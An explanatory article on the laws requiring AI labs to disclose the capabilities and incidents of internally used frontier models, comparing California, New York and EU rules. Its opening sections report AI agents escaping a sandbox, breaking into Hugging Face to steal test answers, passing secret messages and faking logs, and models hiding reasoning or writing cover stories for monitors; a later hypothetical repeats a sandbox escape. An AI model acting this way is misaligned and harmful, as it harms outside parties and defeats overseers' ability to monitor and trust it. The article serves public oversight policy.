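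An internal test in the summer of 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the lab. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The company's researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, to steal the answers to the test.

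Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, Mills reported. Her sources said that in internal tests, both companies had found these models difficult or impossible to contain or control. Labs have often checked for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted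 the companies to stop training new models.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent criminals from misusing them as customers. But it is close to what Kokotajlo and Apollo had warned about, that the most capable systems would work where the fewest people can see them. Nor would the restriction have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve customers.

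OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI's reply is about releases, so it does little to address worries about internal use. Anthropic addressed those worries directly but didn't commit to telling outsiders more. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

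A lab can keep a model internal and still publish what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done this when the news was good. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI used an unreleased model to help prove hundreds of other results. But the public had to learn from anonymous employees that these models might be deceiving their monitors.

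### What the law makes labs reveal

The main American laws on frontier AI are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also starts in 2027. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California uses the same thresholds.

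Both laws require a developer to publish a report on a model's uses and risks when it releases the model to others, but not when the model stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper explain that a large developer must instead publish a general framework that covers how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments, normally every three months.

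In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Neither the public nor rival labs see them, so they could inform the government without speeding up a race, but they may contain little. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but not the underlying test results, and it sets no particular standard for the assessments. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only when they carry out an assessment, and have no minimum standard to meet, they have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments.

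The timing of disclosure is also loosely defined. Frameworks must cover reviewing a model's risks before a company uses it "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". Companies also write their own criteria for when a changed model requires new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be considerably more capable, but if the company counts each change as minor, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary.

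The attack on Hugging Face tested the rules on incidents. California, New York and Illinois all define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

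Even when a lab must report an incident, the public may not find out, because the reports are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

In Europe, whether the AI Act covers systems used only inside a company depends on how regulators read it. Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but they argue that using a system to speed up commercial product development shouldn't count. The accompanying voluntary code of practice requires signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they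 never release the model.

A company must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. But they cite a passage in the Act's preamble suggesting that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. If regulators accept that reading, it seems companies would have to submit the detailed report for such internal models too.

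| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What officials receive about an internal model | A summary of risk assessments, usually every three months | The same | Mainly a general safety framework, on Kwon and Casper's reading |
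| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Depends on the severity of the incident |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for these companies. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large. New York has one advantage over California because it requires large developers to register, so it knows which companies to ask. It opened its registration site on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

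Employees could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The law may therefore not protect an engineer who finds something alarming while training a model. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

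Several proposals for change have followed the attack. Arnold and Llerena want labs to report loss of control and stolen models even when nobody gets hurt, and want officials to have the power to investigate. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Goryachev, who covered the request on a personal blog, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout development. A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*).

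The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for the state to check. It recognises that the state still needs better ways to evaluate what companies tell it, and more information about serious incidents. For internal models, the law so far relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose.

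### One lab's disclosures

Suppose a lab finishes a model in March and plans to use it only for its own research until September, when it will start selling access. A new training technique has given the model abilities that would otherwise have taken four times as much computing. During a test in April, the model escapes its sandbox and reads files on another company's server. Nobody is hurt. If the lab were in California, it might have to send the state one or two confidential summaries before September. It probably wouldn't have to report the incident, and it wouldn't have to publish a report on the model until the release.

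It could disclose much more than this without publishing the technique. Charnock and colleagues list facts that labs should reveal about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of their internal models, and suggest giving the more sensitive ones only to regulators or trusted outsiders. The lab in the example might divide its information like this:

| | For everyone | In confidence, for a regulator and an outside evaluator | For the lab alone |
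|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | That the model exists, its scores on a few tests of AI research, any leap in hacking skills | How much computing it took to train, what share of the lab's computing it now uses | The training technique |
| Use | That it writes code and runs experiments | Which training systems it can change, how long it works without supervision | The detailed workflow |
| The April incident | What happened, who was affected, how long it took to notice | Activity logs, the flaw the model exploited | Unrelated details of the test system |
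| Safety plan | Who may use the model, which uses are banned, what would make the lab stop | Results of attempts to fool the monitoring | Code for the monitoring |

Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the test scores after every major change to a model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The plan is plausible because labs have already released similar information. Anthropic published detailed test results for Claude Mythos and described its leap in hacking skills before putting it on general release. It also said that staff using the model felt about four times as productive on average.

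With this information, other companies could check their own servers for similar intrusions, and academics could challenge the safety plan while the lab could still change it. Nobody would receive code, weights or a recipe. But the example also shows why Bostrom had mixed feelings about openness on capabilities.

News of the model might erase much of the lab's lead. Once a rival knows that such a leap is possible, it might need seven months to produce something similar. It would then catch up in October if it heard in March, when the lab finished, but not until the following April if it heard in September. Publishing the scores in March would therefore shorten the lab's lead from 13 months to seven, a loss as long as Bostrom's whole pause for safety work. The loss would be smaller if the rival was already pursuing the same idea. The lab could avoid most of it by telling only the regulator,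 but academics and other companies would then learn nothing until September.

Rivals can also learn something about the method by combining facts that seem harmless separately. Suppose a leap of this size normally takes six times as much computing as the previous model, and the lab announces that it used only 1.5 times as much. Any competent rival can work out that a better method supplied the remaining factor of four. So the lab should give the computing figure only to the regulator and the evaluator, as in the table.

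The safety plan is harder to separate from the method. If the lab relies on reading the model's written reasoning, outsiders need to know how it trained the model, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may have learned to write it regardless of what it intended to do. And if the secret technique lets the model do much of its thinking without writing it down, the lab can't honestly explain the weakness in its plan without revealing part of the technique. Incidents are also hard to disclose, because a full account of how a model got past its monitors could help thieves, or other models, do the same.

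An evaluator who sees the methods in confidence could close most of these gaps, provided the lab doesn't decide what they may examine. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what its agents had done. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Those limits did more to shield OpenAI's conduct from scrutiny than to protect its training methods.
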